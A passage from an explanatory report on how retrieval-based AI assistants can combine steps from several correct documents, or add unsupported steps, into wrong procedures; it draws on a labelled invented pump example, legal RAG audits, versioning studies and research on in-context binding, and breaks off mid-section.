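# Wrong procedures from correct documents: how retrieval-based AI assistants merge sources and fill gaps

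## What a retrieval-based assistant does, and how correct documents can yield a wrong procedure

A retrieval-based assistant is a language model that answers from passages found by searching a document collection. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Organisations connect such assistants to their equipment manuals, policies and legal databases because a language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which leaves out private documents and stops at a certain date. Search lets the model work from the organisation's own approved text.

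Even when every document in its collection is correct and approved, a retrieval-based assistant can produce a fluent, precise procedure that none of them contains. One step may come from the manual for one machine, another from the manual for a different machine, and a third from no manual at all. Following a single question through the system shows how this can happen.

### One question, from search to answer

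Suppose a technician asks how to clear the low-pressure alarm on a model 300 pump. Much of the work took place earlier, when the organisation loaded its documents. Software split each document into passages, which engineers call chunks. The passage is the unit that the search finds and the model receives. In OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, a reference page for developers, the default passage is 800 tokens long and shares 400 of them with its neighbour. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 800 of them make roughly 600 words of English.)

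An embedding model, which is a separate neural network, then turned each passage into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. OpenAI's file-search tool uses 256 numbers per passage by default. Training adjusts the embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the technician's question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector too, and the search looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

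cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector of the question, d is the vector of a passage, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. To get q · d, one multiplies the vectors' matching numbers and adds the products. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means that they are at right angles. With two numbers per vector instead of 256, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (4, −3) score 0. The score compares two pieces of text, so the pump on the technician's floor affects it only through what those texts say about the pump.

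The search sorts the passages by score and keeps the top few. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the same service, gives a default maximum of ten results, each with its score and source file. Software then puts the text of the chosen passages, the question and some standing instructions into the prompt, which is the language model's input.

The model then writes the answer token by token. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, usually a likely one, and that token joins the input for the next step. For a question x, passages z₁ to zₖ and an answer y, the probability of the whole answer is the product of these steps:

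P(y | x, z₁, …, zₖ) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | x, z₁, …, zₖ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Every factor in the formula includes all the passages, so the model can take one step of a procedure from the first passage and the next step from the fourth. The formula does not require the steps to share a source.

No earlier stage selects a governing document either, meaning the document that ought to decide the answer for the user's case. The system splits documents by length, scores passages by their resemblance to the question using cosine similarity, keeps a set number of them, and generates text according to probability. A technician with three binders would read the pump's nameplate to find out which one applies before opening any of them, but the system has no equivalent step.

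Commercial products add stages to the basic search. OpenAI's file-search tool rewrites the question, breaks a complex one into several searches, runs both keyword and semantic searches, and reranks the results before passing up to 20 passages to the model. In newer "agentic" designs, the language model itself controls the search and can repeat it. *SoK*, a survey of these systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which the model can retrieve, reason, use a tool or stop. The loop gives the model a chance to correct a bad first search, which is a real advantage over searching once. But even a better search can return a passage that is highly relevant to a low-pressure alarm but written for the wrong pump. Unless someone builds in a rule about which document governs, the choice depends on how the model happens to handle the text it receives.

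### An invented example: three documents and five steps

The following pump, its documents and the assistant's answer are all invented. They will serve as the running example in later sections. The collection holds three documents, each correct:

- Manual A covers the low-pressure alarm on the model 200. The operator closes the inlet valve, waits 5 minutes and presses Reset.
- Manual B covers the same alarm on the model 300. The operator leaves the inlet valve open, vents the casing to below 2 bar and holds Reset for 10 seconds.
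- Document C covers filter service on all models. The operator isolates the power, changes the filter and waits 15 minutes.

The technician asks about the model 300. The search returns a passage from each document, and the assistant gives an answer in five steps.

| Step in the answer | Where it comes from | What Manual B has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the inlet valve | Manual A | The valve stays open |
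| 2. Vent the casing to below 2 bar | Manual B | The same |
| 3. Wait 15 minutes | Document C | No wait |
| 4. Hold Reset for 10 seconds | Manual B | The same |
| 5. Log the alarm in the maintenance console | No document | No such step |

Nothing in the wording shows where the pieces were joined. The five steps share the same grammar and level of detail, and their order is plausible: shut something off, release the pressure, wait, reset, write it down. A technician who spot-checks the answer against Manual B may well look up the "2 bar" or the "10 seconds", since people would want to confirm those details, and both will match. Step 1 is the dangerous one because it reverses the manual's instruction. Step 5 may be harmless, or it may send somebody to look for a console that the site does not have.

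### Scope, applicability and support

Four terms help explain precisely what is wrong with this answer. The *scope* of a statement is the set of conditions under which it holds, such as product model, version, date, place or type of customer. A rule or step is *applicable* when its scope covers the user's case. The *governing document* is the one that should decide the answer for that case, here Manual B. A statement is *supported* when at least one retrieved passage backs it, even if that passage is not applicable.

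Support is a deliberately weak condition, met whenever a retrieved passage contains the step. Four of the five steps in the answer are supported, but only two are applicable. An automatic check for whether each step appears in the retrieved text would give the answer 80%, while a pump engineer would give it 40% at best.

Step 3, the 15-minute wait, comes from Document C, which covers filter service on all models, including the 300. The wait follows a filter change with the power off, but the technician is not changing a filter. A passage's scope includes the task as well as the machine, so restricting retrieval by product model alone would not exclude this passage.

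Law gives a clearer example than pumps do, because the text of a legal rule often includes its scope. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) describe a user who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An assistant could accurately cite a real 30-day rule for civil appeals, but that rule does not apply here because the period is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose counting a legal claim as warranted only if its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the recorded context, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the system gives it. They wrote their sample answers by hand to test the scheme, so the paper does not measure how often real products fail it. But the appeal example shows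 that checking whether a citation is real and matches the sentence beside it is not enough to tell whether the answer applies to the user's case.

### Four errors that look alike

A wrong answer about the model 300 can arise in four ways, which are easy to confuse because the technician sees only the finished text.

The search may fail to retrieve the governing document. If it had returned passages only from Manual A and Document C, the prompt would not have contained the figure of 2 bar, and an instruction to "use only the documents" could not have supplied it. In that case the assistant should abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the documents do not settle the question. In the example the search did find Manual B, so this error did not occur.

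The assistant may instead use another document and tell the technician to close the inlet valve, wait 5 minutes and press Reset, which is Manual A's complete procedure. The steps belong together, and a citation would lead to a real page with exactly those words, but the procedure is for a different pump. This substitution is fairly likely when Manual B is missing from the prompt, but it can also occur when Manual B is there. Step 1 of the example is the same kind of substitution, limited to one step.

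Merging means joining steps from several documents. A *merged procedure* is a set of instructions whose steps come from several documents, or from none, and which no document prescribes as a whole. The example is one. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) reports "erroneous combinations of multiple procedures into a single one" in tests on a shipbuilder's manuals. Users often want an answer that draws on several documents. If the site had a general rule that operators wear eye protection when venting any pump, adding it to Manual B's steps would improve the answer. Merging causes errors when it joins statements that do not all apply to the case, or steps that do not fit together.

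*Gap-filling* is supplying a step or detail that none of the retrieved passages contains, as in step 5. That step may be correct, if the site does keep such a log, but the documents don't support it, so the technician can't check it against them.

"Close the inlet valve" could appear in the answer because the search missed Manual B, or because the search found Manual B and the model followed Manual A anyway. These faults need different fixes, the first in the search and the second in the steps after it. Both produce the same answer, so developers can tell them apart only by checking a record of the retrieved passages.

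### Retrieval-augmented generation in 2020

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the basic design. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, attached a search to a language model of 400 million parameters, and trained the two together on question answering. The search ranked passages by the inner product of the query and passage vectors, q · d, without dividing by the vectors' lengths as cosine similarity does. On a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system gave the exact expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a far larger model that had no search. Human judges compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues and found the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the same language model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. The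 errors documented since then do not cancel this large improvement.

Lewis and colleagues built two versions, which differ in how they combine passages. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole answer from each passage separately, then adds the results, giving more weight to passages that the search ranked higher. RAG-Token calculates a weighted sum for each token instead, and was designed this way so that an answer could combine content from several passages. For the quiz topic "Hemingway", one retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*, and the model produced a clue with both titles. As each title began, the weight shifted to the passage that mentioned it.

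After the first token of each title, the weights flattened out, so that no passage stood out. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the model could finish the titles from its training alone. They gave the language model the opening words "The Sun" without any retrieval, and it completed the title. So a single generated sentence from 2020 already contained content joined from two documents and words filled in from the model's training. Both were harmless because Hemingway did write both novels. The same two operations on Manual A and Manual B produce a procedure that leaves a valve in the wrong position.

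The paper presents gap-filling as a strength. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of questions right, while a system that can only copy from passages would score zero. This is useful for trivia, but in a maintenance procedure it means the assistant may still answer when the passage it needs is missing.

In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the copy that matched the date in question, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the older copy, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Lewis and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the system can be updated by replacing its documents. It is equally evidence that a page that was correct in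 2016 will lead to a wrong answer about 2018.

### The vendors' claims and the Stanford audit

Sellers of legal research tools promoted RAG as a way to reduce hallucinations, which are, roughly, false statements that a model presents as fact. In February 2024 an executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its AI research tool. Its competitor LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and Yale in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, tested such claims.

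They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the evaluation, so that nobody could pick questions to suit the result. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. The team pasted each question into the products between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand. Another scorer, using only the written criteria, rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original score 85.4% of the time. The audit was released in two parts. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters had refused requests for access to its main Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results appeared.

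| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without any document search hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations but came nowhere near eliminating them. An error rate alone can be misleading. Ask Practical Law AI, in the last row of the table, matched Lexis+ AI on hallucinations largely because it so often gave no usable answer.

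The audit is relevant to pumps because of how it defines the error. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. They note that computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" when it follows the documents provided, whether or not those documents are suitable, which is what *supported* means in this report. They judged answers against governing law instead. Lexis+ AI failed that test when it described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* for it. *Lopez* is a real case that discusses *Arturo D.* at length because it overruled it. LexisNexis could still say that the link was free of hallucination, in the sense that it led to a real document.

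The audit did not count merged answers separately, so none of its percentages is a rate of merging. More than a third of the questions were about particular jurisdictions or dates, which the researchers chose as hard cases, although the error rates on general questions were only slightly lower. Thomson Reuters replied on its blog, Legal Current, that the results "differ dramatically from our own testing". The audit also tested the products as they were in spring 2024. LLRX cites a July 2025 test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which legal tools scored 78 to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80% and human lawyers 69%. That test used different questions and scoring, so the gap between 65% and 80% does not establish that the tools improved, but the lawyers' score does show that human answers also contain errors.

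More recently, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluated eight systems, pairing two search methods with four language models, on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% for the best system on the civil code to 48.3% for the worst on data protection. On data protection, OpenAI's GPT-5 with a keyword search got only 1.5% of its individual claims wrong on average, yet 20.1% of its answers contained an error, because each answer made about 18 claims. If errors fell independently, a 1.5% chance per claim would put at least one error in roughly 24% of answers of that length, which is not far from the observed rate. One error may be harder to set aside in a procedure than in a legal memorandum, because a technician follows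 the steps in order and may reach the bad one first.

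## Why the search returns passages that do not belong together

A passage can closely match a question in meaning without applying to the user's case. Matching passages apply often enough to make search useful, but they are less likely to apply when a collection holds many documents on one subject, each for a different case, as collections of equipment manuals, statutes and company policies usually do.

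### Similarity and applicability

Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, put the difference in a formula. For a task that turns on rules, the search should return not the passages most similar to the input x but this set:

R*(x) = { r : cond(r) holds for x }

Here r is a rule from the documents and cond(r) is its condition, such as "the pump is a model 300". The definition doesn't use a similarity score or limit how many rules can apply, so there may be none, one or twenty. A search that keeps the top ten passages returns ten even when nothing in the collection applies, unless someone sets a minimum score.

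One example comes from Wikipedia, whose policy requires a neutral point of view. An editor has to repair a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization". A similarity search returns policy passages about describing political movements. The rule that applies, which covers stating disputed characterisations in Wikipedia's own voice, ranks low because it shares few words with the sentence.

To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues collected 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged and had a language model rewrite them using policy passages. With passages chosen by similarity, the rewrite fixed the problem in 53.3% of cases. With passages chosen by a language model, which checked whether the sentence met each passage's conditions, it did so in 59.8%. After the researchers split the policy into single rules, the figures were 54.2% and 64.5%. The gains amount to seven and eleven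 sentences, and a language model did most of the grading, so their exact size is uncertain. The advantage was slight in a test on Python's style guide. Many of its rules describe features visible in the code, so similarity was already a fair guide to which rule applied.

### Why Manuals A and B score almost alike

The pump passages from Manuals A and B deal with the same alarm, valve and button. A toy calculation with invented values shows how this affects the score. Each text has a vector of three numbers: one for the topic, one for the pump model (1 for the 300, −1 for the 200) and one for other details, such as venting the casing.

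| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the model 300 | (10, 1, 0) | |
| Manual A, model 200 | (10, −1, 1) | 0.98 |
| Manual B, model 300 | (10, 1, 3) | 0.96 |

Manual A ranks first although only Manual B matches the model. The topic contributes most of both scores, and mentioning the casing lowers Manual B's score more than matching the model raises it. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but larger components can outweigh a small one in the same way.

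Real embedding models produce scores this close. *SemanticALLI* (2026) gives the example of two requests to a business database, "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel". The requests have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, although DDA and GA4 stand for incompatible ways of attributing revenue. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), when a company amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", the old and new texts get nearly identical scores against a question.

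For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. Across several number formats, 13 embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. This isn't an error rate for product model numbers, because comparing sizes is harder than matching "300" with "300". *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) is closer to the pump case, as it describes how embeddings capture the general type of a thing but blur rare names and serial numbers.

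Keyword search handles exact strings better, but it can match "300" only if the passage contains it.

### How passages lose their scope

Often the passage does not name the model it applies to. Manual B may have "Model 300" on its cover and at the start of each chapter, but not in the alarm procedure. Once software has split the manual, the passage begins "Leave the inlet valve open" and could apply to any pump. *StrucChunk* (2026) describes the same problem in legal documents, where standard splitting separates a provision from the text it depends on.

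Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, found that over 95% of the passages returned from a pool of 362 confidentiality agreements came from the wrong document. One question asked whether Evelozcity's agreement let the recipient independently develop similar information. The top result was the title line of another company's agreement. The correct clause refers to "the Recipient" and does not contain the name Evelozcity. When the researchers added a one-sentence summary of the source document to the start of every passage, the wrong-document rate across four legal collections fell by about half. This is good evidence that lost context caused much of the problem, though clearly not all of it.

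A page break can cause a similar problem. Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, built a search that separately scored each of 279 pages from the manual and parts catalogue for a Lycoming aircraft engine. For one of their eight test questions, about removing a cylinder, the search did not retrieve the full procedure because the procedure continued on the next page. Continuation pages are harder to retrieve because the title that resembles the question is usually on the previous page. Eight questions are too few to show how often this happens.

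Old and new versions of a document cause a different problem. Each may be complete and clearly labelled, but the search can still favour the wrong one. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked for the default value of a setting called "bias" in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The setting did not exist until version 2.1. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because that page had no such setting to describe, while the later pages described it at length. The same could happen to a technician who asks how long to wait before resetting the model 300. The correct source, Manual B, has no waiting step, so the search could rank it below Manual A and the filter instructions, which both have one.

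With plain search, four language models answered between 34% and 58% of Stuhlmann and colleagues' 869 software questions correctly, and between 21% and 26% of 547 questions on amended British statutes. Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures, because the researchers chose questions to test how the models handled different versions, including some about when a change occurred, which is often not stated on any single page. But when the researchers used version labels to restrict the search, one model's score on the software questions rose from 40.5% to 85.5%, so most of its errors came from mixing versions.

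Opening the cited document may not expose the mistake. *TSG Suggester* (2026) notes that when troubleshooting guides for cloud services are near-duplicates, an engineer who finds one has no way to know that another exists and may be more current.

### The toaster, the washing machine and the missing condition

Pinecone, a company that sells search software for these assistants, calls the general difficulty the "applicability problem". Pinecone's *True, Relevant, and Wrong* illustrates it with an invented electricity company that also sells small appliances. A customer with a broken toaster asks for a replacement. The standard warranty covers failures within 24 months of purchase. Customers in "Program X" have 12 months from enrolment and must register first. Some regions send vouchers instead of toasters, and a rule has required troubleshooting beforehand since 1 January.

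The search returns a passage on each of these points. The assistant then states that cover lasts 24 months and also 12 months, and offers a replacement or perhaps a voucher, citing a source for every part. Pinecone calls this a "franken-answer", which is a merged procedure in this report's terms.

The example also contains a fault that better document search cannot fix. The applicable warranty may depend on an enrolment flag in the company's customer database. The documents describe both schemes and are written for readers who already know which one they belong to. A customer who asks about "my toaster" has no reason to mention enrolment and may not know that it matters.

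Shanmugam and Deb, writing for the software company Salesforce, give a similar example in *Why AI Agents Get the Right Facts but the Wrong Answer*. A customer wants to return an $899 washing machine after the general 90-day limit. The product catalogue lists it as a major appliance, which has a 120-day limit. An internal wiki restricts the extension to Gold and Platinum members who spent over $500, and the customer database shows a Gold membership. The search finds the general policy because it resembles the question, and the assistant rejects a valid return. The error comes from a missing passage that belonged with the general policy, not from merging sources.

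Pinecone adds that an informal document can outrank the official one. A supervisor's note titled "Getting rid of that low-pressure alarm on the 300" might resemble the technician's question more closely than anything in Manual B. The similarity score does not measure who wrote a text or what authority they had.

Both articles explain the mechanism clearly, but neither includes measurements, and both companies sell remedies. Pinecone claims that choosing the wrong policy becomes the main error in large collections, which is plausible, but its article gives no evidence.

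### Merged instructions in use

In *The RAG System That Mixed Documentation From Different Products*, the developer Faraz describes this error in a support assistant built for a company with three software products, for customer records, marketing and analytics. All 300 documents went into a single index. Faraz tried 50 questions, found the answers reasonable and launched the assistant.

A user of the customer-records product asked how to export contact data. The assistant told them to open Settings, choose CSV format and a date range, and schedule automatic exports under Advanced Options. The user could not find the menus. Faraz checked the retrieved passages and found that the Settings step came from the right product, but the format and date range came from the analytics manual and the scheduling came from the marketing manual. He then made the assistant ask people which product they had,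 but many did not know its official name.

This is a single, unverified report. Faraz writes that 41% of answers mixed products but does not give the counting method. The account is valuable for its traced example, which matches the invented pump answer almost step for step.

Rossi and colleagues tested the search on the shipbuilder's manuals, where procedures for different faults share symptoms such as drips and loose connections. The search returned four passages per question. These included the correct one for 41% of questions that used the manual's own terms and 19% of those that used generic synonyms. Yet the best language model gave a wrong answer to only 8% of the precisely worded questions that also named the right manual, with incomplete answers counted separately. Related procedures often share steps, so a passage from the wrong one can still lead to a usable answer, which makes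 a bad search harder to notice.

### When better retrieval goes with worse answers

In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) found signs that answers got worse when the search found more of the right documents, the opposite of what we would expect if the search were at fault. They used 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to South Korea's finance ministry, along with the expert replies and the laws cited in them. The collection held 41,389 passages of law. They tested 12 configurations, combining three search methods, two rerankers (models that re-sort the search results) and two language models. In each configuration, the language model received the top 20 passages after reranking.

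For each configuration they fitted a logistic regression:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + β₁ · Recall@200 + β₂ · NDCG@20

P is the probability of a correct answer. Recall@200 is the share of the experts' cited provisions that appeared in the first 200 search results. NDCG@20 is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when those provisions rank nearer the top of the final 20. In one configuration with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the odds of a correct answer were 5.16 times as high at an NDCG@20 of 1 as at 0. The odds at a Recall@200 of 1 were only 0.27 times those at 0, so wider coverage was associated with worse answers.

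The finding about ranking is better supported than the one about recall. Kim and Lee ran the regression for three measures of answer quality, which gave 36 coefficients each for ranking and recall. Eighteen of the ranking coefficients are statistically significant, and all of them link better ranking to better answers. Only four of the recall coefficients are significant, where chance alone would produce about two, and all four link higher recall to worse answers. Kim and Lee attribute this to information overload, but their design cannot show that, because the model received 20 passages regardless of recall. A provision ranked 150th after reranking counted towards recall but never reached the model. The data do support the conclusion that finding the right law does little good unless it ranks near the top.

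In the study, the first 200 search results contained none of the cited provisions for 52% to 56% of the questions. Kim and Lee attribute this to the difference between citizens' everyday language and the wording of statutes. GPT-4o answered 10.4% of the questions correctly without search and at most 13.8% with it. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and between 43% and 61% of its verdicts in the search configurations were inconclusive because they changed when the two answers being compared swapped places.

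### Whether longer contexts remove the problem

Many language models now accept prompts long enough to hold several manuals. Supplying a whole document keeps its headings and any procedures that run over a page intact, which might seem to solve the whole problem.

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) presents TIDE, a benchmark on documents that change over time, with 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs instruments issued between 1969 and 2025. When an amendment changes a duty rate, the old rate remains the right answer for the earlier period. Nine language models answered from memory, then with up to ten clauses found by search, and then with the complete source documents for each question. Free-text answers that depended on a single date scored zero if the date was wrong. The best average score from memory was 35.4%. The table gives the best score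 of any model in the other two conditions.

| Task | Clauses found by search | Complete correct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value set by one named instrument | 94.1% | 88.0% |
| Judge whether a statement has been altered | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| Give the value in force on a stated date | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Work out a date, then give the value | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| Put amendments in order | 31.4% | 66.7% |
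| Answer correctly despite a false premise in the prompt | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 58.1% | 68.5% |

Complete documents helped most when the answer depended on a history of amendments, because a search for similar clauses missed some of the amendments. When one clause was enough, the surrounding text seems to have interfered, and all nine models were worse at judging altered statements with the full documents. The false premise in the last task was a wrong version of a rule, much like an outdated instruction that a user pastes into a question. Even with the correct documents in the prompt, the best model overcame it in little more than a quarter of cases. The nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, and later ones may do better.

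The right-hand column also makes whole-document retrieval look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers had already picked the correct documents. An assistant would have to pick them itself or receive the whole collection. Sun and colleagues tested something close to receiving the whole collection by putting every rule from the source document into the prompt. On the Wikipedia task, the stronger of their two models fixed 63.5% of the sentences this way, compared with 60.8% with the best similarity search and 68.2% when the prompt held only the applicable rules. On questions about basketball's labour agreement, the same model did worse with all 195 rules (39.7%) than with none (42.9%). Retrieving more passages did not steadily improve results on either task.

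Longer contexts therefore prevent some losses of scope but not others. With all of Manual B in the prompt, the technician's assistant has the model name and every step. If the prompt also includes all of Manual A, the assistant still has to choose between the two manuals, and a longer context cannot supply an enrolment flag that none of the documents mention.

### Signs in the search log

A useful search log records each question with the text, score, source file and version of every passage that reached the model. For the model 300 question, these entries would point to the search:

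| What the log shows | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| Manual B is in the collection but not in the results | The search missed the governing document |
| Passages from Manuals A and B have nearly equal scores | The score barely distinguishes the two models |
| Questions about the 200 and the 300 return the same list | The model number has no effect on the ranking |
| A passage contains no model name or version | Splitting cut it off from its heading |
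| A passage stops mid-procedure and no other result continues it | The search treated one procedure as separate pieces |
| Two versions of one manual appear together | Nothing restricts the search to the current version |
| Manual B appears only when the question uses its exact terms | The search depends too heavily on wording |

A fact that no document contains will not appear in such a log. For that case, Shanmugam and Deb suggest taking one failed question, listing every fact and condition needed for the right decision, and comparing the list with what the assistant received. For the washing machine, the list would include the product class, the membership tier and the price.

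The comparison can also show that the search was only partly at fault. If the prompt contained Manual B's complete procedure and the answer still begins with closing the inlet valve, the search found the governing document. It also returned Manual A, but the language model put Manual A's step into the answer.

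## How the model merges passages from different documents

Once Manual B is in the prompt, a wrong step comes from the way the language model combines the passages it has received.

### Three passages in one sequence

The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens. Software may put a line such as "Document 2: Manual B" above a passage, but that line is just more tokens in the sequence. Although the model can learn to use such labels, nothing in its design separates one document from the next.

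Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw information from the tokens before it. Each token i has a query vector qᵢ and each token j has a key vector kⱼ. The weight that token i gives to token j is:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over every token m up to and including i. Token i receives a weighted average of information from these tokens. Because an exponential is never zero, standard attention gives every earlier token some weight, whichever document it came from.

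In an invented example, the model is about to write the first step and only two earlier tokens matter. The word "open" in Manual B has a score of 3 and "closes" in Manual A has a score of 2, so the formula gives them weights of 73% and 27%. A real model performs many such calculations in every layer, so 27% isn't the chance of a wrong step. But Manual A's instruction still enters the calculation, even though Manual B's has a higher score.

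The mixing starts before the model writes anything, because the tokens of a later passage can draw on an earlier one. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found traces of this in Qwen3-32B, an open model. They gave it lists of eight fictional characters, each with one trait, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. The probe could read both a character's own trait and the previous character's trait from the tokens describing that character. The model encoded the two traits in largely separate directions, so the earlier trait carried over but could still be identified as the previous character's.

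### How a model ties a step to its product

To answer the technician correctly, the model has to tie "leave the valve open" to the 300 and "close the valve" to the 200. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied it by giving a model short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asking which city one of them lives in.

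They proposed that the model marks each pair with a shared tag, and that it does so by addition:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The entity e is Alice or Bob, the attribute a is France or Thailand, and k is the pair's number. The vectors f carry the content and the vectors b carry the tag. The model stores their sum, Γ. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

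If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples, then swapped the tags on the countries inside a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, without changing the text. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, so the model now placed Alice in Bangkok. When they also swapped the tags on the names, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the tags determine the answer, at least in texts this simple.

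The tie can also fail. When the researchers gave the two pairs artificial tags that were close together, accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is what guessing between two cities would give.

Later work looked at what the tags contain. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of a model's activations encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing this part changes which attribute the model matches to which entity. Order works well for matching them when there are two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters with up to 20 pairs.

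The researchers used prompts like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question. They designed two versions of a prompt so that three possible signals would each lead to a different answer, then ran a model on both and copied its internal state from one run into the other. A *positional* signal picks out a group by its place in the list, such as the second. A *lexical* signal picks out the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Ann". A *reflexive* signal points directly to the answer word, such as "pie".

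The positional signal controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of a small Gemma model, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. The more groups there were, the weaker the signal became in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combined effect with this formula:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

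Yᵢ is the score of the answer in group i. The three terms are the positional, lexical and reflexive signals, which point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R. Each w is a weight. The lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of a single group. The positional signal follows a bell curve N, whose width σ grows towards the middle of the list. In an invented example where σ is 0.5, the neighbouring group gets 14% of the correct group's positional score. If σ is 3, it gets 95%, so position hardly distinguishes the two groups. The full formula matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 95%. A version with only an exact position scored 44%, which was lower than the score for giving every group the same probability.

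The 20% figure comes from prompts in which the researchers deliberately made the signals disagree, so it is not an accuracy rate. In an ordinary prompt the signals point to the same group, and in a separate test where they did, the model consistently gave the right answer. Errors are more likely when one signal is missing. When the researchers removed the word that the lexical signal pointed to, the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the right group.

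A passage that has lost the heading "Model 300" may leave the assistant in a similar state, since nothing in it matches the number in the question. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested equipment manuals. Distance probably adds to the problem. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened, and with 10,000 tokens of filler the positional signal almost disappeared for most of the first half of the list. Ten passages of 800 tokens each total 8,000 tokens, which is close to that amount.

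### Information that is present but unused

A wrong answer does not show whether the model failed to bind the step or bound it correctly and then gave a different one. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tried to distinguish these two failures. They gave 16 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, a list of eight names with an obligation for each, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 98% across the models.

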